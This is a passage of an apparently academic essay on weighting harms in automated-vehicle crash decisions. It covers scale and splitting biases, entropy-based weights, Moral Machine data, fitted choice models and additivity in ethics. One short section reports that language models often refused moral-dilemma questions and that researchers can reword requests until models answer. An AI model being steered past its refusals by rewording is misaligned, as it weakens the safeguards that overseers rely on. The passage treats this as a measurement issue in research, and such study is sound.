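With the new weights, the verge still narrowly beats the ditch, with a harm score of 0.49 to the ditch's 0.51. But if the analyst rescales the scores to the new ranges and keeps the old weights, removing an option that nobody wanted turns this near tie into a clear win for the ditch. The verge is now the worst option for the child and the dog, so it scores 0.66 + 0.08 = 0.74, while the ditch scores 0.26.

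Monat proposes a fixed scale, with end points that do not depend on the options. A buyer might score car prices on a scale from $4,000 to $6,000 even if the cars on offer differ by only $150. Monat argues that people prefer to keep their weights constant, so analysts should give them scales that allow it. Monat also doubts whether swing weights should be used with fixed scales, because combining them seems to count the range twice. This double counting does not occur if people judge the same range that the scale covers.

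For deaths, the fixed scale is the number of expected deaths. There is also a moral reason to prefer this scale, since it would be odd to think that a child's life became less valuable because somebody deleted an option. Monat describes six experiments by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron. In five of them, people's weights did not change with the range of outcomes. Beattie and Baron suggested that people may have "true" weights that stay the same in every context, possibly for moral reasons. People who keep their weights constant are right that the value of a life doesn't depend on the available options. The error comes from applying those weights to scores that the analyst has stretched to fit the options.

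### Splitting and anchoring

Even with a fixed scale, the way an analyst divides up the list affects people's answers. Suppose a list has three entries, harm to children, harm to drivers and harm to animals, and someone weights them equally. Harm to children gets 1/3 of the total weight. If the analyst splits harm to children into deaths, injuries and psychological harm, the list has five entries, and if the person again weights them equally, harm to children gets 3/5.

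In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had participants assign weights in value trees with three objectives and three to six attributes. Participants gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of the tree. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat smaller when weights were inferred from judgements of whole options. The researchers suggest that spelling out a concern makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

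In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) propose that splitting bias arises because people start by dividing the weight equally among the entries they see, then adjust towards their real views but stop too soon. For example, someone who thinks children should get 50%, but moves only halfway there from an equal split, will give them 42% on the list of three and 55% on the list of five.

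To test the idea, Jacobi and Hobbs asked employees of an electric utility to weight the environmental and economic effects of ways to expand the power system. Each employee set the weights twice, once with all the effects in one list and once by working down the tree. The results supported the proposed mechanism, and they used their model to estimate what the weights would have been without the bias.

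Working down a tree does not remove the problem, because people then start from an equal split at each branching. The tree in the previous section had three headings: harm to people (three properties), harm to animals (two) and property damage (one). An equal split among all six properties gives harm to people a total weight of 1/2 and property damage 1/6, while an equal split among the headings gives each 1/3. Someone who starts from an equal split and adjusts too little will therefore give property damage more weight when working from the headings.

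### What averages hide

Much of the evidence on splitting consists of average weights for groups. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that averages cannot show whether a given person is biased. They also point out that averages tend towards equal weights, even if few people weighted the properties equally.

In Pöyhönen's example, a tree has two objectives, one divided into two properties and the other into four. The group's average weight for the first objective was 53% when people weighted the objectives directly, but only 36% when they weighted the properties. These averages suggest a large splitting bias, but one member of the group gave that objective 23% and 21% in the two cases, which is almost perfectly consistent.

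The objection limits what the early experiments showed, but it doesn't eliminate the bias. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen, 2001) reports a later experiment in which dividing a property could either raise or lower its weight, and changing the tree could change the order of the properties. An analyst therefore can't correct everyone's answers by the same amount. It is better to ask each person twice, with different trees, and show them any discrepancy.

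Averages are also risky when people disagree about ethics. If half of a group gives a dog's death no weight and the other half makes it a tenth as bad as a driver's, the average weight is 0.05. That makes twenty dogs' deaths as bad as one driver's, which nobody in the group believes. With the other weights unchanged, the first half would choose the verge and the second half the ditch. Using the average leads to the ditch, so the second half gets its choice without anyone having argued that it should.

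It is hard to say how much these biases matter outside the laboratory, because most of the experiments used students with no stake in the result. In *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000) were surprised to find no reports of biases in real applications, and thought analysts had ignored the risk. Pöyhönen attributes the lack of reports to analysts not checking for biases.

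Trade-off questions have a clear advantage when one harm may be fifty times as bad as another, because respondents can express such a ratio and the analyst can show them what it implies. Pöyhönen considers any of the methods acceptable if a skilled analyst uses it interactively and follows up on inconsistencies, and that may be true for choosing a job or an apartment.

### An expert panel on automated vehicles

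Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles*, used direct ratings to compare policies for introducing automated vehicles. They assembled 19 experts in fields such as transport engineering, ethics, political science and computer science, most of whom also co-wrote the paper. The experts assessed 13 harms and eight benefits under four scenarios: the present system without automated vehicles, unregulated introduction, regulated introduction with private ownership allowed, and regulated introduction with ownership by commercial fleets only.

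The harms included deaths of drivers and passengers, injuries to others, damage to the natural environment, time lost in traffic, crime and the loss of driving jobs. There was no separate entry for children or animals. The experts rated each harm under each scenario from 0 ("no harm") to 3 ("extreme harm"). After seeing the results, they rated the harms again from 1 to 10.

On both scales the present system had the highest total harm, followed by unregulated introduction, then regulated private ownership, with regulated fleets lowest. The harm that fell most with automation was the loss of status people suffer when, for example, they lose their driving licence because of failing eyesight. Job losses did not follow the general pattern, and the experts saw no clear trend in harm to communities, such as the marginalisation of particular groups. Their ratings varied most for damage to the environment.

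The experts also weighted the 21 harms and benefits, using as many points as they liked, and the researchers rescaled each person's points to total 100. All but a couple of the experts had similar views on what mattered most. When the researchers combined the weights with the ratings, regulated fleets had the lowest harms and the highest benefits, slightly ahead of regulated private ownership.

The weights have several of the faults already described. The paper does not report asking the experts to compare ranges. A 3 for deaths and a 3 for lost time both mean "extreme harm", but nothing establishes how many hours in traffic are as bad as a death. An expert may also have counted the seriousness of death twice, in the rating and again in the weight. The list overlaps too, because it includes injuries to other people as a harm and a fall in pedestrian injuries and deaths as a benefit. There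 are 13 harms and eight benefits, so someone who starts by weighting every item equally gives harms 62% of the weight before thinking about any of them.

The main result probably holds despite these problems, because the four scenarios rank in the same order when the totals are unweighted. The result depends mainly on the experts' predictions of what each policy would do, and those could be wrong however carefully anyone sets the weights.

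### Weights from simulated results

Some researchers have tried to set weights without asking people. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) consider military simulations that generate too many choices for a person to judge each one. They propose that people first design the ethical measures. A computer then sets the weights from the variance of the simulated results (how widely they spread around their mean), and people choose among the final options.

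Their example is an autonomous weapon that meets an enemy armoured column. The example uses two properties, force protection and proportionality. Force protection stands for the military advantage of attacking, and proportionality stands for how ethically acceptable the attack is. Higher scores are better for both. The researchers simulated two scenarios and wanted to know which was more suitable for using the weapon.

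| Simulated result | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for force protection | 15 | 8 |
| Average score for proportionality | 4 | 10 |
| Variance of force protection | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Variance of proportionality | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The basic method has three steps. For each property, the computer works out each scenario's share p of the total variance. The shares are 0.74 and 0.26 for force protection, and 0.20 and 0.80 for proportionality. It then calculates the property's entropy, a measure of how evenly the variance is spread:

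E = −Σ p log p

Finally, it divides each entropy by the sum of the two. With natural logarithms, the entropies are 0.58 and 0.50, so the weights are 0.54 for force protection and 0.46 for proportionality.

Akay and colleagues also tried two variants. One compares the variance shares with an expert's prior estimates of them, and the other compares each property's entropy with that of the other properties. The choice of method changes the answer:

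| Method | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Scenario 1 total | Scenario 2 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Comparison with expert | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison with other properties | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

All three methods have problems. The researchers say that a property should not get a high weight if its variance is similar for every course of action. But entropy is highest when the shares are equal, so the basic method gives such properties high weights. It also ignores the overall size of the variances. If both variances for force protection were a thousand times smaller, the shares and the weights would be the same.

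The comparison with an expert gives a property more weight the further the simulation's results are from the expert's estimates. Force protection gets only 0.07 because the expert's estimates of 0.70 and 0.30 were close to the simulation's results. If they had matched exactly, force protection would have had no weight. When there are only two properties, the comparison with other properties gives each a weight of one half, whatever the data.

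Better formulas could fix these faults, but variance would still be a poor basis for moral weights. A moral weight sets how much of one good or harm someone should accept in exchange for another. The variance of a simulated result measures how much that result changes between situations, not how bad it is. Akay and colleagues suggest, for instance, that casualties should get less weight if they are high in every scenario. But a harm that is the same under every option already has no effect on the ranking, and if casualties do differ between options, reducing their weight would make that difference count for too little.

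Akay and colleagues acknowledge that their weights differ from a person's judgement of importance. They reply that the decision maker has already approved the measures, including a range for each one that reflects its moral importance. If so, the scores already include the moral trade-offs, and the computer should add them up without further weighting, which would change the trade-offs the decision maker approved.

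Variance could still be useful for deciding which situations to simulate next. But Akay and colleagues also suggest that an autonomous system could derive weights this way and use them to decide whether to fire at a target. The rate at which it traded military advantage against ethical limits would depend on how much its simulations happened to vary.

A method that adds public opinion has a similar weakness. Liu, Luo and Sheng (2024), in *Applying AVWEWM to ethical decision-making during autonomous vehicle crashes*, wrote 116 crash dilemmas and collected 1,006 questionnaires about them. They used entropy to weight five properties across 84 of the dilemmas. Their basic version gave species a weight of 0.32, harm 0.21, the number of people 0.20, obeying traffic laws 0.17 and age 0.10. These weights depend on how the properties varied across the dilemmas, so a different set could produce different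 weights even if the public's views were the same.

Liu and colleagues then adjusted the calculation to account for how many respondents chose each option. On 40 test dilemmas, the basic version agreed with the majority in 34 and the adjusted version in 35. At least eight of those test dilemmas had also helped to set the weights, since 84 of the 116 dilemmas were used for that purpose.

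## Inferring weights from the choices people make

Few people can say how many dogs' deaths are as bad as one driver's, but almost anyone can say which of two crashes they would rather avoid. An analyst who collects enough of these choices can infer the weights that best explain them, so respondents don't have to produce numbers or think about ranges. But the analyst has to assume something about how weights turn into choices, and the inferred weights are only as good as that assumption.

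### How the fitting works

The analyst shows people pairs of outcomes, records which one they choose, and looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose the outcome with the better score, and do so more reliably when its advantage is larger. Let V(A) be the weighted total of everyone who survives under option A, so that a higher score is better. The chance that someone chooses A over B is then

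P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(A) − V(B)))

This logistic formula gives 50% when the scores are equal, and approaches 0 or 100% when they are far apart.

Suppose the fitted weights are 3 for a child, 2 for a driver and 0.04 for a dog, which have the same ratios as the weights in the car example. The formula then makes these predictions:

| Whom to save | Score difference | Share saving the first |
|---|---|---|
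| One child or one driver | 1 | 73% |
| One child or two drivers | −1 | 27% |
| One driver or fifty dogs | 0 | 50% |
| One driver or one dog | 1.96 | 88% |

The trade-off rate is the ratio at which choices split evenly, here fifty dogs to one driver. The overall size of the weights reflects how consistently people choose. If respondents were tired and chose more erratically, the fitted weights might fall to 1.5 for a child, 1 for a driver and 0.02 for a dog. Only 62% would then save the child over one driver, but a child would still count for 1.5 drivers.

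The last row of the table suggests that choices between one person and one animal are almost no help in deciding whether 50 or 500 dogs match one driver. If a dog's weight were 0.004, so that 500 dogs matched one driver, the share saving the driver over one dog would rise only from 87.7% to 88.0%.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma has two groups of one to five characters, and the visitor chooses which group dies. The twenty possible characters include a girl, an elderly man, a doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

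A session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 test six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each. The contrasts are people or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, female or male, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The website also randomises whether the car has to swerve to save a group, whether the group is in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Because of this, a preference for young characters can't simply be the result of old characters crossing on red more often.

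For each contrast, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often respondents spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas, but they did not fit weights. For age the difference was 0.49, which means respondents spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%.

The other two strong preferences were for sparing more lives and for sparing people over pets. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports that Japan had the weakest preference for larger groups of the 130 countries analysed, but the difference there was still 0.374. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) examined 45 dilemmas in which the car was heading for people, an equal number of pets were in the other lane, and there was no crossing signal.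 In 44 of them, between 74.5% and 88.7% of respondents saved the people. The preference for leaving the car on its course was much weaker, at 0.06.

These differences depend on which dilemmas the researchers chose to show, so they are not weights. Awad and colleagues expect that showing dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as old people against old people, as often as dilemmas with different groups would have halved the effect of age and left the effect of numbers unchanged. Numbers would then have looked about twice as important relative to age, even though nobody's values had changed.

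The results for single characters are also easy to misread as weights. In the random dilemmas, the probability of being spared was 0.15 higher for a lone girl than for a lone adult, and 0.16 lower for a lone cat. As weights, these figures would put a cat about as far below an adult as a girl is above one. A more likely explanation is that a lone character often faces a larger group and is sacrificed whoever it is, so the cat's probability can't fall much below the adult's.

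Preferences also varied between countries. Awad and colleagues found three clusters: a Western one covering North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and a Southern one including Latin America and France. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, which also had a much weaker preference for people over pets. Respondents from individualistic cultures favoured larger groups more strongly, and those from countries with more economic inequality treated characters of high and low status more unequally. A single set of weights for the whole world would misrepresent at least one of these clusters.

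The respondents were not a representative sample. Most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties, and all had chosen to visit the site. That may matter less than it seems, at least in the United States. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match the population by age, gender, income and education, only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much.

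Every death in the Moral Machine is certain, which is a more serious limit for the car example. The results can't show whether people would consider a 0.02 chance of killing a child one-fiftieth as bad as certainly killing one.

### What a forced choice leaves out

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not answer that a car should ignore age or gender. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked about half of 2,352 American and British participants to choose which of two groups to save, and gave the rest the additional option of treating both groups equally. When participants had only two options, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available.

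People might have picked the third option only because it didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to kill without considering personal features, and 92.6% preferred this when the choice was between men and women. The exception was obeying the law, where 53.1% wanted cars to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers.

Both sets of answers could be sincere. Someone who thinks gender should hardly matter may still use it to break a tie when the website requires an answer. If everyone has the same slight preference, nearly everyone will make the same choice, and the logistic formula will convert their agreement into a large weight. A share of 87.7% corresponds to a score difference of 1.96, the same as the difference between a driver and a dog in the invented example. Using the formula this way assumes that agreement reflects strong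 preference, and forced choices alone can't show whether it does.

The equal-treatment option is also limited because, like Germany's rule 9, it covers what a car may do but not how bad each death is.

### Fitting weights to individuals

Pooling people's choices also hides their disagreements, but 13 choices per person are too few to estimate each person's weights from those choices alone. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) therefore supplements each person's choices with information about their group.

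The model represents the characters and their situation with 18 abstract features. A female doctor, for example, counts once as female and once as a doctor. The value of an outcome is the sum of the weights for all the features of the characters it spares. Overlap between features causes fewer problems here than in a list of harms weighted by hand, because the computer fits all the weights together. The weight for "doctor" is what being a doctor adds to the value of sparing a character, beyond the character's other features.

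Kim and colleagues then assumed that each person's weights come from a distribution for their group, such as their country:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here wᵢ is one person's list of weights and w_g is the group's average list. Σ_g describes how much the weight on each feature varies within the group and which weights tend to be correlated. If people who give a high weight to babies also tend to give a high weight to pregnant women, a person's choice about a baby is evidence about both of those weights.

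To test the model, Kim and colleagues fitted it to each respondent's first eight choices and used it to predict the other five. They repeated this with samples of 4 to 128 people and compared the results with those of three simpler models. Two of these gave everyone the same weights, one for whole characters and the other for abstract features. The third estimated each person's weights from that person's choices alone, so adding people did not improve its predictions. The full model predicted choices better than all three, and its predictions improved as the sample grew.

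Response times gave some independent support for the model. The 1,727 American respondents tended to take longer over dilemmas in which the model's predicted chance of swerving was close to 50%, as one would expect if its predictions correctly distinguished the hard cases.

Eight choices can't determine 18 weights on their own. A Danish respondent who never sees a doctor in a dilemma gets a weight for doctors that comes largely from other Danes, and someone with unusual views will look more conventional than they are. These estimates are reasonable for prediction, but it would be odd to present them to a respondent as their own moral view.

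The test also doesn't show whether people would make the same choice if they saw the same dilemma again. The Moral Machine can't be used to check this, because it draws on about 26 million possible dilemmas and a visitor is extremely unlikely to see one twice. Awad and colleagues did find similar average effects at every position in a session, from the first dilemma to the thirteenth, but averages can stay the same while individuals change their minds in opposite directions.

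### Choices at the wheel

People who choose between cartoon scenarios by clicking might choose differently if they were driving. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, put participants in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Obstacles appeared out of the fog, usually one in each lane, and participants had to hit one unless a lane was empty. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups. Participants had four seconds to decide in some trials and one second in others.

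The researchers tested whether a single "value of life" for each obstacle could predict people's choices. When people had four seconds to decide, the fitted value was 2.76 for the boy and 2.12 for the man. With that difference of 0.64, the logistic formula gives a 65.5% chance that a person choosing between them spares the boy.

They compared this scale with a model that had a separate number for each of the 153 pairs. Unlike a single scale, the larger model can represent preferences that go round in a circle, and it put the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer and the deer above the goat. But the single scale predicted choices left out of the fitting slightly better, getting 91.6% correct against 89.3%.

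This is weaker evidence for precise weights than it may seem. Many of the choices were easy, such as between a person and an object, and a model with just five values (for an empty lane, objects, animals, people and groups) predicted 91.2% of choices correctly. The researchers also excluded three participants because most of their choices contradicted the model, which makes the model look a little more accurate than it was.

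The fitted values also don't mean that a boy is worth 1.3 men, because adding 10 to every obstacle's value would bring the ratio of a boy's value to a man's close to 1 without changing any predictions. To find a trade-off rate, researchers need choices between different numbers of boys and men.

When participants had only one second to decide, the single scale's accuracy fell to 80.8%, and the gap between the highest and lowest values halved. When one lane was empty, they hit the only obstacle 12% of the time, compared with 2.8% when they had four seconds. Most of those collisions were presumably mistakes, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that participants in a hurry thought lives were more equal.

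Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues later compared realistic scenes with text, and virtual reality with an ordinary screen, in *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019). Participants chose similarly throughout, sparing children in about 90% of cases and elderly people in about 10%. Time limits of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds weakened the effect of age, but the researchers found no clear difference between limits of about four seconds and no limit. In one of the two experiments, participants valued elderly people more in visual scenes than in text descriptions. The researchers suggest that the virtual characters may have looked younger than intended, or that a text label makes age more prominent.

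The method matters much more in some other dilemmas. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save a group of people is to push a man to his death. Only 10% of participants who read about it said they would push him, but 63.3% of those in virtual reality did. Traffic dilemmas may be less sensitive to the method because they are mostly about who the victims are, whereas the footbridge dilemma is about whether to break a rule against killing.

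In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) varied the number of people in each lane. Of 189 participants, 182 chose to hit one person rather than two, and the same number chose to hit one rather than six.

The plain logistic formula can't explain this result. Odds of 182 to 7, or 26 to 1, imply that one adult has a weight of 3.26. The score difference is five times as large in the choice between one person and six, so the formula predicts odds of 26 to the power of five, or about 12 million to 1. The seven participants who hit six people probably made a mistake or followed some other rule. A better formula would allow for both, instead of treating every unexpected choice as a sign that the two scores are close.

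Faulhaber and colleagues also looked for the group size at which participants changed their choice. When saving a group on the road meant hitting one person on the pavement, the best-fitting switch point was between two and three people. When it meant driving off a cliff, the switch point was between four and five, although about half the participants were consistently willing to sacrifice themselves even for the smallest group.

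Some participants said afterwards that they had driven into the group rather than off the cliff because the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone. Their choices depended on how likely they thought the deaths were, as well as how bad the deaths would be. An analyst who assumes that everyone expected the pedestrians to die will overestimate how much these participants valued their own lives.

### What a simple weighted model misses

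A weighted sum can predict most choices and still fail badly in particular kinds of case. Agrawal and colleagues looked for such failures in 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their starting model had a weight for each character, a penalty for groups crossing illegally and a penalty for groups that the car had to swerve to save. They also trained a neural network, which can learn combinations of features that nobody has specified, and studied the dilemmas in which the two models' predictions differed most.

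The network's predictions provide a comparison because the raw choices can mislead. In one of the 45 dilemmas about people and pets, 99.4% of 649 respondents apparently killed four people to save a dog and three cats. This is hard to believe, since large majorities saved the people in the other 44. The network, which had learned from all the dilemmas, predicted that only 17% would save the pets.

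*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), a preliminary version of the study, gives a clearer example of a real failure. A pregnant woman is crossing illegally in front of the car, and a cat is crossing legally in the other lane. Among respondents, 77.9% saved the woman. The network predicted 79.7%, but the weighted model predicted only 41.1%, because its two penalties added up to more than the difference between its weights for a woman and a cat. People seem to count jaywalking against someone much less when the alternative is hitting an animal than when it is hitting another person.

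Agrawal and colleagues added rules for such cases, including one that favours people whenever the choice is between people and animals. They then repeated the comparison and added more rules until the revised model was about as accurate as the network.

| Model in the full study | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Character weights only | 71.9% |
| Character weights and penalties | 75.6% |
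| Weights, penalties and added rules | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row shows the upper limit on accuracy. Respondents disagree about the same dilemmas, so even someone who always predicted the majority's choice would be wrong about a fifth of the time.

Rules found by searching through data can be accidental, so the researchers tested three of their findings in new experiments. In the first, participants chose between saving a person and saving a dog, and were 11% to 28% less likely to save the person if that person was a criminal. The second experiment compared a child with an old person, and then added an adult to each side. In a weighted sum this should make no difference, because the extra adult adds the same amount to both totals. But when the child's side was crossing illegally, participants tended to be less willing to save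 it if it included an adult. Apparently they excused a child for crossing illegally alone, but thought an adult should have known better.

The third experiment suggested that people's view of the facts can depend on whom they want to save. When there was no crossing signal, participants treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as halfway between a legal and an illegal pedestrian, but treated a man or a large person almost as if they were crossing illegally.

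Raising accuracy from 75.6% to 76.8% is a small gain, and someone who only wants to predict choices could reasonably keep the simpler model. The gain matters more to someone who wants to use the weights to decide what a car should do, because in cases like the pregnant woman and the cat, the simpler model favours an outcome most people reject.

### Weights implied by language models

Researchers now fit similar models to language models' answers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicits language models' preferences, computes utilities from them and examines the resulting exchange rates, another term for trade-off rates. It concludes that language models have coherent value systems that do more than repeat biases in their training data.

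Coherence in this sense means that one set of numbers can account for many choices, but those numbers may change if the questions are worded differently. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that the framing of a dilemma shifts language models' choices. In a small survey of 20 people, all three variations also made respondents more willing to choose an action that broke a rule, so the problem affects weights fitted to people's choices as well as models'. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tests 14 language models on 27 trolley problems under ten ethical framings, and also checks whether the models' answers conflict with their explanations. Weights fitted to the answers alone would miss any such conflict.

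Other studies give language models the Moral Machine's dilemmas. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) generated dilemmas on the same dimensions as the original. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 10,000 dilemmas and calculated the same nine effects that Awad and colleagues had measured in people. It then summarised the gap between a language model and people as a distance:

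d = √Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)²

Here mᵢ is the language model's effect for factor i and hᵢ is the human effect. A low d means that the model's choices resemble people's on average, but a high d can result from very different choices. For example, two hypothetical models might match people on every factor except age. One ignores age, so its effect is 0 and its distance is 0.49. The other always saves the younger group, so its effect is 1 and its distance is 0.51. The distances are almost equal, although the first model complies with Germany's rule against distinguishing people by age and the second breaks it whenever the groups differ in age.

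*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that, in initial tests, language models often refused to answer these dilemmas because of built-in safety mechanisms. Researchers can reword the request until the model answers, but a refusal may be the closest available equivalent to Bigman and Gray's third option. Rewording could therefore lead them to measure a preference between victims that the model would not otherwise have expressed.

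### From described weights to justified weights

Even if a set of weights predicted every human choice, it would not follow that anyone ought to use it. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) make this point in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* about the Moral Machine and the model that Kim and colleagues fitted to its data. They argue that premises which only describe the world can't entail a conclusion about what is right. For example, "most respondents saved the child" doesn't entail "cars ought to save the child" without a further premise about why the respondents' choices should count.

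Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject the premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed preferences, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery and racism. Designers can leave race out of the dilemmas, as the Moral Machine's designers did, but that is an ethical choice that needs a reason, and the reason may also apply to gender and social status.

Another possible premise is utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most utility. Researchers often call the fitted numbers utilities, but these numbers measure how strongly onlookers favour one victim over another, not the pleasures and pains of the people affected that Bentham added up. For example, respondents in the Moral Machine tended to save executives over homeless people, but that is no evidence that an executive's death causes more suffering.

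Fitting the weights to experts' choices, as the developers of the program W.D. did, may not be safer. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker argue that nobody can check whether experts' intuitions are reliable without an independent way of identifying the right principles. Experts also disagree with one another.

An appeal to democratic legitimacy is more promising. Automated cars will distribute risk among everyone who uses the roads, and people have a claim to a say in rules that put them at risk. Awad and colleagues argue that engineers and ethicists should not make these decisions alone, and that even an agreed ethical solution would be useless if citizens disliked it and refused to use the cars. They don't think policymakers have to follow the results, but they hope the experiment will encourage governments to hold inclusive public consultations.

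Public acceptance matters for a practical reason, even if the public is wrong. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, a rule that puts people off buying them will lead to more deaths, and policymakers should take that into account.

The claim that people should have a say in rules that affect them is a moral premise, so it can help to justify a rule. But whether it does depends on how people adopted the rule, and those affected should have had a chance to hear arguments and object. Averaging the choices of people who happened to visit a website doesn't meet that standard, especially when most of them were young and the result puts older pedestrians at greater risk.

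Using the fitted weights may even make a policy less legitimate. In their third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two automated cars should be allowed on the road, a question much closer to the one a legislature has to answer. One car considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, while the other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. Most respondents (89.9%) chose the first car.

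## When moral considerations do not simply add

A plain weighted sum gives a driver's death the same weight whatever else is true of the outcome. People often judge differently. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, for example, participants seemed to excuse a child's jaywalking only when no adult was there. If such judgements are right, better weights won't fix the sum, because the mistake is adding up the properties separately.

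### Separability

A weighted sum adds a separate amount for each property. It therefore requires separability, which means that a property's contribution to the total does not depend on the levels of the other properties.

The condition can fail when the driver is at fault. Suppose the car in the running example came round the bend too fast because the driver had overridden its speed limit. Many people think that someone who creates a danger has a weaker claim to protection from it. An analyst might try to include this view by adding "fault" to the list of properties, with a weight of, say, 0.03. But the driver is equally at fault whether the car brakes, enters the ditch or steers onto the verge, so all three totals rise by 0.03 and the verge still comes out best by 0.002. Any other weight would also leave the differences between the totals unchanged.

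What these people believe is that fault changes how much the driver's death counts. If it halves the weight of that death, the result is different:

| Option | Driver not at fault | Fault added as a term | Fault halves the driver's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.150 |
| B: ditch | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.030 |
| C: verge | 0.058 | 0.088 | 0.053 |

The ditch is now clearly best. A much smaller reduction would also have changed the choice, since the ditch becomes the best option once the driver's weight falls below 0.96.

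An analyst who checks the properties one at a time can miss this problem, because the driver's death makes the outcome worse whether or not the driver was at fault. The problem appears only when the analyst compares that death with another harm. A better test is to ask how high a risk to the driver is as bad as a 0.04 risk to the child, first for a blameless driver and then for one who caused the danger. Someone who thinks fault halves the driver's weight will answer 0.06 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. If a weighted sum were correct, the two answers would be the same.

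The philosopher Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, argues that separability is the real requirement and that addition is only a convenient way to express it. On his account, if replacing some features of one outcome makes it better, the same replacement must make any other outcome better too. Given certain technical assumptions, a sum can represent any ranking that meets this condition.

### Kagan's additive fallacy

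Philosophers can assume additivity without writing down a formula, and they often do so in contrast arguments, which test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. A famous example is James Rachels's 1975 argument that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to inherit a fortune. Jones goes into the bathroom with the same plan, but sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones could easily save him but watches him drown.

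Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to the reasoning behind such arguments. Rachels's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The two cases are exactly alike, except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's.
3. If a factor matters morally, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor.
4. Therefore, the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself.

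Kagan challenges the third premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argues that it depends on the "Additive Assumption" that the status of an act is the sum of the separate positive and negative effects of its factors. If each factor always adds the same amount, changing one must change the total. Without that assumption, a factor could matter in some cases and not in others.

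One of his objections is that contrast arguments lead to contradictory conclusions. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* (Woollard, 2012) illustrates this with a mountain rescue worker who is driving Alastair and Bryan to hospital for life-saving treatment. In one case, a boulder is rolling towards Charlie, and stopping to free him would mean reaching the hospital too late. In the other, the boulder is blocking the road, and the worker can get past only by pushing it onto Charlie. Driving on in the first case seems permissible, but pushing the boulder in the second does not. By the reasoning of the third premise, the rescue cases show that killing is worse than letting die, and the bathroom cases show that it isn't.

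Kagan also asks why the factors should add rather than, say, multiply. Multiplying by 3 changes any number except zero. A factor that worked this way could matter in most cases and have no effect in a few.

Intuitions about such cases may also be too coarse to detect a small difference. Woollard quotes Richard Trammell, who compares the problem to telling two wines apart after mixing both with green persimmon juice. A willingness to murder a child for money could similarly obscure the difference between killing and letting die.

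Other philosophers reject the earlier premises, which would block the argument against additivity. Scott Hill denies that the cases are exactly alike, because Jones could choose between killing and letting die and Smith could not. Frances Kamm suggests that Smith's behaviour might be worse. She thinks that if killing the culprit would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

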